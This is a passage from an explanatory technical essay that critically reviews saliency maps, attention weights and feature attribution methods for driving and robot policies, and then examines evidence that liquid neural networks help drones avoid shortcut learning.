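The first test replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, with a new map made at each stage. The second test used a new network trained on images whose labels had been shuffled. This network can get more than 95% of its training images right by memorising them, but it learns nothing about how images relate to their correct labels. If a map looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one, the map can't be explaining that relation.

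Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed, because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight in the network was random. It computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those pictures by Grad-CAM's maps, also failed.

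Integrated Gradients is a popular method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. With several layers randomised, a person could still make out the bird from the original photograph in its map, but the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive had lost all correlation with the original ranking almost as soon as the first layers were randomised. The method multiplies gradients by the image, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradients are noise. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no trained network, and its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. A person judging maps by eye could easily accept one that contains no information about the network.

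Later work mostly supports these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) showed that some failures can be fixed. It modified a method that multiplies gradients by the image so that the outline of the input disappears when it should.

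Adebayo and colleagues did not test VisualBackProp, but it would fail the first steps of their weight test because its calculation omits the fully connected layers. Randomising those layers would ruin the car's steering but leave the map unchanged.

Passing both tests shows only that a map depends on the trained network. Debugging requires that dependence, but a map can have it without identifying what the network relies on. Grad-CAM passed both tests and still can't distinguish the drone that follows red from the one that follows chairs.

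### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a stronger result about methods with two properties that many researchers consider desirable. They call a method complete if its feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. A method is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different sets of other features.

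An invented policy with one input shows the problem. Suppose braking depends only on x, the brightness of the brake lights ahead, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the current image. With a single feature, completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0). Consider three possible policies:

- f(x) = x;
- f(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5, then 3 − 2x;
- f(x) = 2x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − 2x.

The brake lights score 1 for both of the first two policies. But if the lights brighten to 1.1, the first policy's braking rises to 1.1, while the second's falls to 0.8. Dimming the lights to 0.9 raises the third policy's braking from 0 to 0.2, even though their score of 0 for that policy suggests they have no effect.

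The theorem generalises this example under two assumptions. First, the baseline must include feature values outside the small range around the current value that the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks usually meet the second condition.

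A user then tries to tell from a feature's score which of two behaviours the model has, for example whether more of the feature raises or lowers the output. Sensitivity and specificity are the user's worst-case probabilities of being right when the model has one behaviour or the other. For any complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than guessing at random.

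This is a statement about the worst case, so it leaves open whether the networks engineers train in practice are easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried to infer from the scores whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. However, the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, and debugging a car doesn't require knowing the effect of one pixel. Scores summed over all the pixels of a vehicle in the image might be more informative.

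The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, which always give the right answer for a small enough change. It also doesn't apply to VisualBackProp, Grad-CAM or attention weights, whose scores are not complete in this sense, so it isn't evidence for or against their reliability.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to know whether it changes by at least ε when the feature rises by up to δ. Trying n random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

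1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a 5% range for the feature and a 1% change in the output, five tries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features. Testing all combinations of pixels is therefore infeasible, but deleting a stopped vehicle as a single unit takes only one extra run.

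Developers still use Integrated Gradients on driving models and compare the resulting maps by eye. *TuringPAI* (2026) shows maps for the planned paths of two versions of a driving model. One version's maps concentrate more on important objects and show more response around a vulnerable road user at the front left. The paper says this may indicate an additional cue for the plan. Removing that road user from the image would test this directly.

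### Does attention explain a prediction?

Attention weights have a better claim to explain a network's output than many other maps, because the network uses them to compute that output. The main dispute over this claim is about language models.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that read a text with a recurrent encoder and then take an attention-weighted sum of the results. If attention explained the prediction, removing a word with a large weight should usually change the prediction more than removing a word with a small one. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a word's attention weight and the effect of removing it averaged between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the dataset. Gradients generally agreed with the effect of removal much better.

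They also changed the weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. For one negative film review, the network put a large weight on the word "waste". Shuffling the weights typically changed the prediction by only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then found a very different set of weights, concentrated on the word "was", that gave essentially the same prediction. A person shown the second map would give a different explanation for why the network classified the review as negative.

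Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention weights can't be set freely, because trained layers compute them. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text without producing a network that would generate them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. Some of the tasks barely needed attention. On a set of news articles, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, which helps explain why shuffling the weights made little difference there.

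Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to copy the original's predictions while placing their attention weights on different words. This worked, although the weights could not move as far from the originals as in Jain and Wallace's search. To test whether the new weights were as meaningful as the old ones, they gave each set to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, the simpler network had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to differ. On the anaemia dataset, one of the four, the altered weights worked as well as the originals.

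The original weights therefore usually contain real information about which words matter for the task. But a second network can use that information even if the first network's prediction didn't depend on it, just as a probe can find a stopped vehicle in a policy that doesn't brake for it. Jain and Wallace's strongest evidence about reliance is that attention agrees only weakly with the effect of removing words, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say they found that part of the work convincing. They conclude that attention can offer a plausible explanation, but that researchers should be wary of treating it as the one faithful explanation.

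Jain and Wallace's results also suggest that attention is more trustworthy when a network encodes each word separately. In a simpler network that did this, the agreement between attention and gradients on film reviews was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 for the recurrent one. A recurrent encoder mixes information from the whole text into every position before applying attention, so a weight on "waste" is partly a weight on the words around it. The transformers in driving planners also mix their inputs, which may be one reason attention was a poor guide to the objects that affected PlanT 2.0's plan.

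Attention can also look the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model told not to use a certain word. The average share of attention on that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it didn't.

### Training a policy to attend to the right objects

If attention on irrelevant parts of the image causes bad driving, moving it to relevant objects should help. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, tried this in CARLA with CIL++, a camera-based policy trained by imitation. They made masks that mark nearby vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders. During training, they added a penalty to the usual imitation error:

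λ Σⱼ Mⱼ log(Mⱼ / Aⱼ).

Mⱼ is the share of the mask in image region j, Aⱼ is the share of attention that the transformer's last layer gives to that region, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when Mⱼ and Aⱼ are equal in every region. The policy doesn't need masks after training.

With 14 hours of training data, the success rate in an unfamiliar town rose from 41% to 79%. With four hours, it rose from 16% to 65%. With 55 hours of more varied data, it rose from 70% to 73%, which is within the variation between test runs. However, the car committed fewer infractions, and its driving score rose from 36 to 58.

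These are large improvements, but they don't show that attention was the reason. The masks also give the network information about where vehicles and lanes are, which an ordinary cloned policy has to infer from the expert's actions. Training the same network to predict the masks as a separate task, without directly changing its attention, would help separate the two effects.

Porres and colleagues tested two other ways of using masks. In both, a second network predicted the masks while the car drove. Adding the predicted mask to the input as an extra channel left the success rate at 42%. Multiplying the image by the mask, which blacks out everything outside the mask, raised it to 66%. A policy can't use a background it never receives, so this gain is better evidence that the background had been hurting performance, although a simpler image may also be easier to learn from.

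Even a policy trained with the attention penalty might not rely on the highlighted objects, because a large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect on the action. Porres and colleagues measured driving performance but not the effect of removing a vehicle. The masks also mark a car parked safely out of the way the same way as one stopped in the lane.

The penalty makes the attention maps much easier to read, and Porres and colleagues present this as a benefit. But training the maps to be readable makes them less useful as evidence, because they would highlight vehicles whether or not the policy used them properly. A confusing map is not good evidence of a shortcut either, because Porres and colleagues found that ordinary CIL++ produced unreadable maps even when it drove perfectly.

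### Using maps to choose what to test

The best defence of saliency maps is that they suggest hypotheses quickly. A gradient map is quick to make, while testing every object in every scene can take thousands of runs. In an example from Atrey and colleagues' survey, Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it and carried on along its usual route, which gave them evidence of memorisation that the maps alone had not.

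A map can also help locate a failure that an intervention has exposed. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions given to robot policies without changing the scene. The policies' intermediate predictions changed with the new words, but attention from the word for the new target could stay on the original object. This suggests that the policies processed the new instruction but did not connect it to the right object in the image.

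Recent evaluations test this defence by masking what a map highlights and letting the robot continue. In *GRAF-VLA*, Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) combined attention with gradients to make maps for Evo-1, a vision-language-action model that controls simulated robot arms. Each time the model planned a new batch of movements, they reselected the most important regions and masked either those regions or everything else. As a control, they did the same with random regions of equal size.

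The maps consistently beat random regions on two collections of tasks, Meta-World and LIBERO, so they contained information about what the policy needed. They beat averaged attention weights less consistently. On Meta-World, the maps were better until so much of the image was masked or restored that the methods could no longer be told apart. On LIBERO, they were better only when more than half of the image patches remained. Plain attention is therefore of some use as a guide, although Jain and Wallace were right to doubt it as an explanation.

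The random control matters because any mask can disturb a policy. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) builds the control into its score for robots that follow spoken-style directions:

score = log π(a | image) − log π(a | masked image) − average drop for random masks.

Here π(a | image) is the probability of the action the policy chose. A positive score means that masking the highlighted regions made that action less likely than masking random ones did. The paper combines this score with a measure of how well the map matches the relevant objects. That second measure could hide a shortcut, because if a policy steers by a mailbox, a map that correctly highlights the mailbox would score lower.

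An input's effect on the next action may also be a poor guide to how much the whole task depends on it. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) ranked parts of a robot policy's input by their effect on whether the robot eventually succeeded. When it reran the policy with the top-ranked parts removed, or with only those parts kept, this ranking identified what the task required better than a ranking by effect on the next action. A car might similarly change its current plan only slightly for a distant pedestrian, yet need that change to avoid a collision later.

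These newer results fit the older criticisms quite well. The better maps beat chance, but researchers established this by intervening, mainly on robot arms and navigation tasks. In driving, *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) proposes a more modest use of maps for planners such as UniAD, as a warning that a plan may be wrong. This could work even if the maps don't correctly explain the plans, because a warning only has to appear when errors are likely.

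Engineers who use saliency maps to choose tests may never test objects that the maps don't highlight. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) points out that several factors usually influence a driving decision, while a saliency map tends to highlight only the most prominent. If a policy slows down for both a stopped vehicle and a mailbox, the map may show mainly the vehicle. An engineer who removes only the vehicle will confirm that it matters but miss the mailbox, so a sound test also removes some objects that the map doesn't highlight.

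## Do drone experiments show that liquid neural networks rely on causes?

A group at MIT argues that liquid neural networks are less prone to shortcuts because of the equations they are built on. In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) trained drones to fly to a target in the woods by imitating a human pilot, then flew them on a city campus without further training. Liquid neural networks had the best success rates there, which the researchers attribute to the networks' ability to capture a task's cause and effect. In MIT News' *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, Daniela Rus, director of the group's laboratory, credits the method's "causal underpinnings".

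The case combines a mathematical argument that liquid networks are causal models with evidence from flights and saliency maps.

### How liquid networks work

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, introduced the design and tested it on predicting sequences of measurements. It is a recurrent network whose memory changes according to a differential equation:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f(x, I)) ⊙ x + f(x, I) ⊙ A.

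Here x contains the states of the network's units, I is the input, τ contains fixed time constants, and A contains learned constants. The function f is a small neural layer that takes both the state and the input.

A time constant measures how slowly a unit responds. In this equation it is τ / (1 + τf), which changes with the input, hence the name "liquid". For a unit with τ = 2 seconds and A = 3, the time constant is 2 seconds while f is 0, and the state decays towards 0. If a chair comes into view and f rises to 1, the time constant drops to 0.67 seconds and the state moves towards 2.

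The trained weights inside f stay the same during a flight, although MIT News describes the network as one whose parameters can change over time. Only the units' speed of response changes.

The drone experiments use two versions. The neural circuit policy, or NCP, connects liquid units sparsely in four layers, a layout inspired by the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and solves the equation numerically. The closed-form continuous-time network, or CfC, replaces the equation with an approximate solution:

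x(t) = σ(−f t) ⊙ g + (1 − σ(−f t)) ⊙ h.

The layers g and h each output a candidate state, and σ turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. The state starts as an equal mix of the two and shifts towards one of them as time t passes, at a speed set by f. According to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), the CfC is as accurate as the original and needs much less computation.

### The argument from dynamic causal models

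Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*, supplied the theory. They compare liquid networks with dynamic causal models, which neuroscientists use to study how brain regions influence one another. A simple model of this kind has the form

dx/dt = (K + I B) x + C I.

K contains the units' fixed influences on each other. B describes how the input changes those influences, which Vorbach and colleagues call internal intervention. C describes the input's direct effect on the units, which they call external intervention.

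Their proposition states that a liquid network is a dynamic causal model if f is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that its output can't change faster than some fixed multiple of the change in its input. The proof has two steps. First, a standard theorem guarantees that the liquid equation has exactly one solution from any starting state, so the network's past determines its future. Second, the coefficients B and C exist. If f = tanh(Wᵣx + WI + b), where Wᵣ and W are weights and b is a bias, then differentiating the equation gives

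C = W(1 − f²) ⊙ A

and

B = W(f² − 1) ⊙ [2Wᵣ f ⊙ (A − x) + 1].

Changing the weights changes B and C, so the network can represent both kinds of intervention.

Vorbach and colleagues contrast this with two other designs. They say a neural ODE, a more general network defined by a differential equation, is not a causal model in its basic form. They say a direct proof isn't feasible for the LSTM because it has no direct relation to dynamic causal models, but they accept that its gates, which set how much memory to keep based on the current input, could count as implicit interventions.

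### Does a causal equation make a network learn causes?

The two steps of the proof don't separate liquid networks from other networks. Vorbach and colleagues accept that a neural ODE also has a unique solution when its function is Lipschitz-continuous. Their equation for it contains no input, which makes it easy to conclude that it can't represent interventions. Their equation for the liquid network doesn't show an input either, but the proof adds one. Adding an input to a neural ODE in the same way gives

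dx/dt = tanh(Wᵣx + WI + b).

For a single unit, C is then W(1 − f²) and B is −2WᵣW f(1 − f²). With both weights equal to 1, no bias, a state of 0 and an input of 0.5, C is 0.79 and B is −0.73, so this neural ODE also has intervention coefficients. The liquid equation resembles the neuroscientists' model more closely because it multiplies the state by a function of the input, but the two steps of the proof don't depend on that resemblance.

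A larger problem is that the interventions in the proposition act on the network's own state and input. They test the third sense of "causal" given at the start of this subject, in which changing the input changes the output, and a policy that brakes for mailboxes is also causal in that sense.

Suppose a liquid unit receives two numbers, the position of a chair in the image and the position of a tree beside it. In every training flight, the two positions change together. A unit with weights of 1 for the chair and 0 for the tree produces the same output as one with weights of 0 and 1, so both fit the recordings equally well. Both also satisfy the proposition. If somebody moves the chair away from the tree, only the first unit will follow the chair.

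Vorbach and colleagues also argue that gradient descent, the usual training method, turns liquid networks into causal models, because the network's equations have a unique solution, which lets a program retrace the network's states backwards and calculate how each weight affected the error. This explains how the network can be trained, but training by imitation still rewards relying on a shortcut as much as relying on the real reason for an action.

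Liquid networks could still tend to learn causes in practice. Their equations might make some solutions easier to find than others, and experiments could show such a tendency even without a proof.

### Simulated flights

Vorbach and colleagues trained five kinds of network in a photorealistic simulator. The drone had to fly to a red cube, chase a moving target, or "hike" along a series of markers. The researchers compared the liquid network with a CNN (a convolutional network without memory), an LSTM, and two continuous-time networks, ODE-RNN and CT-GRU. All training took place in clear weather, and each percentage in the table comes from 50 closed-loop flights.

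| Successful flights (%) | CNN | LSTM | ODE-RNN | CT-GRU | NCP (liquid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target, clear | 36 | 24 | 18 | 40 | 48 |
| Fixed target, fog | 6 | 22 | 10 | 8 | 40 |
| Fixed target, light rain | 32 | 22 | 18 | 60 | 52 |
| Fixed target, heavy rain | 2 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 60 |
| Fixed target, view blocked at times | 4 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
| Moving target, clear | 50 | 66 | 52 | 38 | 78 |
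| Moving target, fog | 42 | 62 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Moving target, light rain | 54 | 56 | 62 | 48 | 84 |
| Moving target, heavy rain | 28 | 44 | 44 | 42 | 54 |
| Hike, clear | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 30 |

The NCP did best in eight of the ten conditions. Its lead on the hike is far too large to be due to chance, but its lead over CT-GRU on the fixed target in clear weather is only four flights out of 50, which chance could easily explain.

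As in driving, the open-loop results on the hike did not match the closed-loop results. On forest recordings of the hike, ODE-RNN predicted the expert's actions better than the NCP did (−0.896 against −0.676, where lower is better). But in closed loop, ODE-RNN completed 2 of 50 hikes, while the NCP completed 15.

Fog and rain change the whole image at once, so these flights show how well each policy works on degraded images. They don't test whether the NCP follows the cube itself or something that accompanies it. To examine this, Vorbach and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlighted the cube for the NCP but not for the other networks.

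### Flying to a red chair

Chahine and colleagues then compared the networks outdoors on a real drone. A human pilot flew it to five targets in the woods in different seasons. The researchers trained each network to predict the pilot's commands from the camera images, then fine-tuned it on a single target.

The researchers also created artificial flights, which more than doubled the training data. A program took a photograph containing the target and cropped it repeatedly, so that the target seemed to move to the centre and grow. The turning command for each crop was 0.01 times the target's horizontal distance from the centre, in pixels. The target's position therefore causes the command by construction. But the rest of the photograph moves with the target, so a tree next to the target predicts the command almost as well.

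In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. A flight succeeded if the drone came within 2 metres and kept the chair in the centre of the image for 10 seconds. Each network flew 40 times in each of four places:

- Training Woods, where the pilot had recorded the training flights;
- Alternative Woods, a nearby spot with a different background;
- Urban Lawn, a campus lawn with buildings in view;
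- Urban Patio, a brick patio with several other chairs, at least one of them red.

| Successful flights (%) | CfC (liquid) | NCP (liquid) | LSTM | ODE-RNN | GRU-ODE | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Woods | 85 | 100 | 82.5 | 62.5 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Alternative Woods | 95 | 95 | 92.5 | 82.5 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Urban Lawn | 90 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 0 |
| Urban Patio | 67.5 | 52.5 | 27.5 | 25 | 17.5 | 0 |

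GRU-ODE and ODE-RNN combine a recurrent network with a differential equation, and TCN applies convolutions over time. TCN barely managed the task even in the training woods, so its failures elsewhere are weak evidence about distribution shift. The LSTM is the only comparison network that flew the drone about as well as the liquid networks in both woods.

### Is the robustness exclusive to liquid networks?

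The abstract by Chahine and colleagues says that this level of robustness "is exclusive to liquid networks", in both the differential-equation form (the NCP) and the closed form (the CfC). With 40 flights per result, chance can move a success rate by many points. A standard way to measure this is the Wilson interval,

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of flights, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The last column of the next table combines the intervals of the two networks into one for the difference between them.

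| Comparison | Liquid network | LSTM | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CfC on Urban Patio | 27 of 40 (52% to 80%) | 11 of 40 (16% to 43%) | +40 (18 to 57) |
| NCP on Urban Patio | 21 of 40 (37% to 67%) | 11 of 40 (16% to 43%) | +25 (4 to 43) |
| CfC on Urban Lawn | 36 of 40 (77% to 96%) | 25 of 40 (47% to 76%) | +27.5 (9 to 44) |
| NCP on Urban Lawn | 23 of 40 (42% to 71%) | 25 of 40 (47% to 76%) | −5 (−25 to 16) |

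The CfC's advantage over the LSTM is real on both the patio and the lawn, at least for these trained networks. The NCP's advantage is less certain on the patio, and it has none on the lawn. Between the training woods and the lawn, the NCP's performance fell by 42.5 percentage points and the LSTM's by only 20. The flights therefore support a claim about the CfC much better than a claim about liquid networks in general.

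These intervals also leave out the variation between training runs, which matters because training the same design again can produce a network that flies much better or worse. The researchers chose one final network of each type by its error on recordings. Forty flights of one CfC and 40 of one LSTM therefore measure those two networks precisely, but they cover only one example of each design.

### Distance, decoys and disturbed images

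In a range test in the training woods, Chahine and colleagues changed only the starting distance. At 10 metres, the LSTM, NCP and CfC each succeeded in all 10 flights. At 20 metres, the CfC succeeded in nine, the NCP in five and the LSTM in none. At 30 metres, the CfC succeeded in two, the NCP in one and the LSTM in none. The gap at 20 metres is strong evidence that the CfC could respond to a smaller image of the chair, but it doesn't show which property of the chair the CfC responded to.

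The researchers also tested the policies on the lawn with the red chair turned and with half of it hidden behind a black curtain. Turning the chair by 90 degrees reduced the CfC's success rate by about 10%, the NCP's by about 40% and the LSTM's by about half. With half the chair hidden, the CfC's rate fell from 90% to about 60%, while the NCP's rose slightly. Both changes left a red object in view, so a policy that flies to anything red could pass both tests.

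Decoys are a better way to separate colour from shape. In the "hiking with adversaries" test, the drone had to visit three target chairs in turn, with a blue bin, a yellow chair and two red chairs of different builds as decoys. The CfC completed 70% of its hikes (14 of 20) and the LSTM 30%. A policy that steered by red alone should often have flown to the wrong red chairs, so this result is the best evidence that the CfC used more than colour.

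However, success on the hike depended on the network's saliency map as well as its flying. A program read the map during flight. When the bright patch grew large enough, the program counted the target as reached and sent the drone up to look for the next one, so a network that flew to every chair but produced a faint map would have failed. Knowing which object the unsuccessful drones approached would reveal more about their reliance on colour, but the success rates don't show this. The patio test introduced the decoys and a new background together, so either could explain the LSTM's failures there.

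The CfC also followed a moving target on the lawn for longer than the LSTM did, reaching an average of 8.8 checkpoints compared with 5.8. On a windy, sunlit sports field, the CfC picked up the target more than twice as often as either the LSTM or the NCP, so the two liquid networks again differed.

In the final stress tests, the researchers changed the noise, brightness, contrast or colour saturation of recorded images. They compared the path each network commanded before and after the change, and the CfC's path moved least in all four cases. This stability is useful, but a network whose output didn't depend on the camera images at all would get a perfect score. The NCP did well with the first three changes but worse with altered saturation, so it may have relied on colour. Removing the colour would have been a stronger test.

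### When the map finds the chair and the drone flies away

Chahine and colleagues call the saliency maps "great empirical evidence" that liquid networks learn more robust visual features. The maps of the NCP and CfC highlighted the chair more clearly from the start of the flight. All six networks had convolutional layers of the same design, so differences between their maps reflect what those layers learned when trained with different controllers.

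Two of the researchers' own observations weaken this evidence. In some flights, the LSTM's map highlighted the chair, but the drone flew away from it or towards a decoy. Altering the training images improved every network's map by centring it on the target, but the other networks still didn't fly reliably in new places.

The researchers explain this as a poor match between the LSTM's visual layers and its recurrent controller. That is plausible, since VisualBackProp shows only the convolutional layers. But the CfC's map leaves out its controller too, so a bright chair on either network's map can't establish that the network flies towards the chair. The evidence that the CfC responded to the chair comes from its flights, where it kept reaching the chair in places with new backgrounds.

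Vorbach and colleagues had relied on maps even more heavily. They describe the network's attention profile as the cause of its next movement, and they cite maps as evidence that an LSTM's gates don't help it learn causes. But the later LSTM's map highlighted a chair while the drone flew elsewhere, which is a counterexample to the first claim.

### Tests that would measure reliance directly

The stress tests ran a network on original and altered recordings and compared the commands, which is most of what a direct test needs. Instead of changing the brightness of the whole image, a program could move the chair 50 pixels to the right and leave the trees where they are. Under the rule used in the artificial flights, the turning command should then change by 0.5. Moving only the trees by 50 pixels should not change the command. If a policy steers by the trees, its command would change when the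 trees move and stay the same when the chair moves.

Real pilots don't follow that rule exactly, so the first change might not be 0.5, but the comparison would still show whether the chair or the background controls the turn. The edit would have to last for several frames because the controllers have a memory.

Other edits could test for particular shortcuts. Painting the chair blue would show whether the drone follows its colour, and removing the chair would show whether the drone flies forward even without a target.

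The last test matters because Chahine and colleagues describe a drone version of the copying found in driving, in which a network infers from the images that the drone is moving forward and commands it to keep doing so. They believe that the altered training data solved this for almost all the networks. To check, a researcher could show a network the same final image after two different sequences of earlier images, one from an approaching drone and one from a drone hovering in place. The right command is the same in both cases, so a large difference between the network's two commands would expose the copying.

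Finally, training an LSTM controller on the CfC's frozen visual layers would test the explanation for the LSTM's failures. The cause would be the controller if the drone still flew away from the chair, and the visual features if it flew well.

### From a simulated room to the real world

The closest follow-up, from the same MIT group, is *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*. The researchers rebuilt a room from photographs as a realistic simulation and trained drones only in that simulation. The drone had to approach a coloured sphere, then turn left if it was red and right if it was blue. Colour is a causal feature in this task, so comparing a policy's behaviour on the two colours tests whether it relies on colour.

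They trained three CfC networks. One learned from images at irregular intervals and received the time since the last image, while the other two learned from 3 or 9 images per second. The LSTM learned from 3 images per second, close to the real drone's rate of about 2.6.

| Successful flights (%) | Simulated room | Real room | Real room, red | Real room, blue | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
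| CfC, irregular intervals | 96 | 75 | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| CfC, 3 per second | 79 | 55 | 25 | 85 | not flown |
| CfC, 9 per second | 64 | 55 | 50 | 60 | not flown |
| LSTM, 3 per second | 72 | 12.5 | 5 | 20 | 0 |

The fairest comparison is between the CfC and the LSTM that were both trained on 3 images per second. They did about equally well in simulation. In the real room, with 40 flights each, the CfC was ahead by 42.5 percentage points (95% interval: 22 to 58). This is good evidence that the trained CfC transferred better from simulation to reality.

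But the same CfC succeeded with 85% of blue targets and only 25% of red ones. A policy that always turned right would succeed with every blue target and no red one, so this network may have been biased towards turning right. Some failures came from losing sight of the target before the turn, so the figures don't prove this bias. They do show that a liquid network can complete most flights of one kind without reliably handling the target's colour, which should decide the turn.

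In another test, the researchers trained the networks in a simpler simulator with unrealistic images and tested them in the realistic one. The targets were still red and blue spheres, but all four networks had success rates of only 3% to 23%. The researchers conclude that realistic training images are crucial. If the liquid networks had learned to rely only on the target, the change in the room's appearance should have mattered much less, although the spheres also looked somewhat different.

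The appendix also shows how much the results depend on chance in training. The researchers trained the irregular-interval CfC five times on the simpler simulator's data and tested each version on a hike of up to 100 targets. They did the same with an LSTM that also received the time since the last image.

| Average targets reached | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
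| CfC | 94.4 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 94.2 | 7.2 | 41.1 |
| LSTM with time | 9.9 | 9.8 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 6.0 |

Two of the five CfC runs did far better than any LSTM run, and the other three were in the same range as the LSTMs. A rank test on these ten runs gives a p-value of about 0.42, so they can't establish a reliable difference between the designs. On an easier test, in which the target started in a corner of the image, the five ordinary LSTMs succeeded 95% of the time on average and the five CfCs 89%.

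This variation makes the single trained networks in the chair experiment harder to interpret. The researchers chose the run with the lowest validation error, which only partly solves the problem because errors on recordings are a poor guide to closed-loop performance.

### Results from other groups

In MIT News, Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London called the chair flights remarkable and said they would help to make robots more reliable "if these results are confirmed in other experiments". Some later papers treat the findings as settled. *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) cites the superior generalisation of liquid networks in drone flight, and *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025) repeats the explanation that the networks use dynamic causal modelling. Both papers are citing earlier work on these points,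 so they don't confirm the findings.

A driving experiment gives a different result. In *Depth Matters*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2025) trained a one-tenth-scale car to steer around an indoor track using colour and depth images. They combined four recurrent networks, an LSTM and three liquid designs, with five ways of processing the images. The liquid designs were the original liquid time-constant network (LTC), the CfC, and a newer variant called LRC. One of the researchers, Radu Grosu, had helped develop the original liquid network, so the group had no obvious reason to favour the LSTM.

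With four of the five image-processing methods, the LSTM had the lowest steering error on recordings. The researchers then tested the most promising combinations of network and image-processing method on the real car. Four completed five laps without a crash: two with an LSTM, one with a CfC and one with the LRC. When the researchers added random noise to the images, only one of the four still finished. It used an LSTM, and it kept going when they tripled the noise.

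This contradicts any general claim that only liquid networks are robust. It doesn't show that LSTMs are more robust, because the four cars also processed depth differently. The successful LSTM received depth as a fourth colour channel, while the CfC used separate visual layers for colour and depth. The test also covered only one kind of disturbance, noise, and involved no decoys or new scenery.

Clement and colleagues also used VisualBackProp and found that the LSTM's map changed least when they added noise. Its similarity to the original was 86% at the lowest noise level and 67% at the highest. They suggest that this stable attention may explain the car's robustness. But the map leaves out the LSTM itself, so it mainly shows that the visual layers were stable.

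Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific explanation for the success of liquid networks, which is that they handle irregular timing well. In *LNN-Fly*, they trained drones to avoid obstacles using a laser scanner and a modified CfC that receives the time since its last update. They trained the policies at 30 updates per second and then tested them at slower rates. The table gives successes out of 20 simulated flights.

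| Updates per second | LNN-Fly | LNN-Fly, told a constant interval | Standard CfC | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30, new scan only every fifth update | 18 | 19 | 17 | 11 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 | 18 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| 5 | 12 | 5 | 10 | Failed |

The LSTM did as well as the other networks at the normal update rate but failed at five updates per second. Most LNN-Fly flights also failed at that rate when the researchers gave the network the wrong time between updates. They conclude that a continuous-time equation isn't enough and that the network needs the true elapsed time.

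Timing could therefore explain part, but probably not all, of the liquid networks' advantage on real drones, whose computers don't process images at perfectly regular intervals. In the MIT group's simulated hikes, giving an LSTM the elapsed time raised its average from 1.4 targets to 6.0, still far below the CfC's average. In the real room, a CfC trained at the wrong rate still did much better than an LSTM trained at nearly the right one.

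The laser scanner measures distances, so these drones couldn't have used colour or scenery as a shortcut. LNN-Fly completed all 20 indoor flights on a real drone, but the researchers report that it does much worse with fast-moving obstacles.

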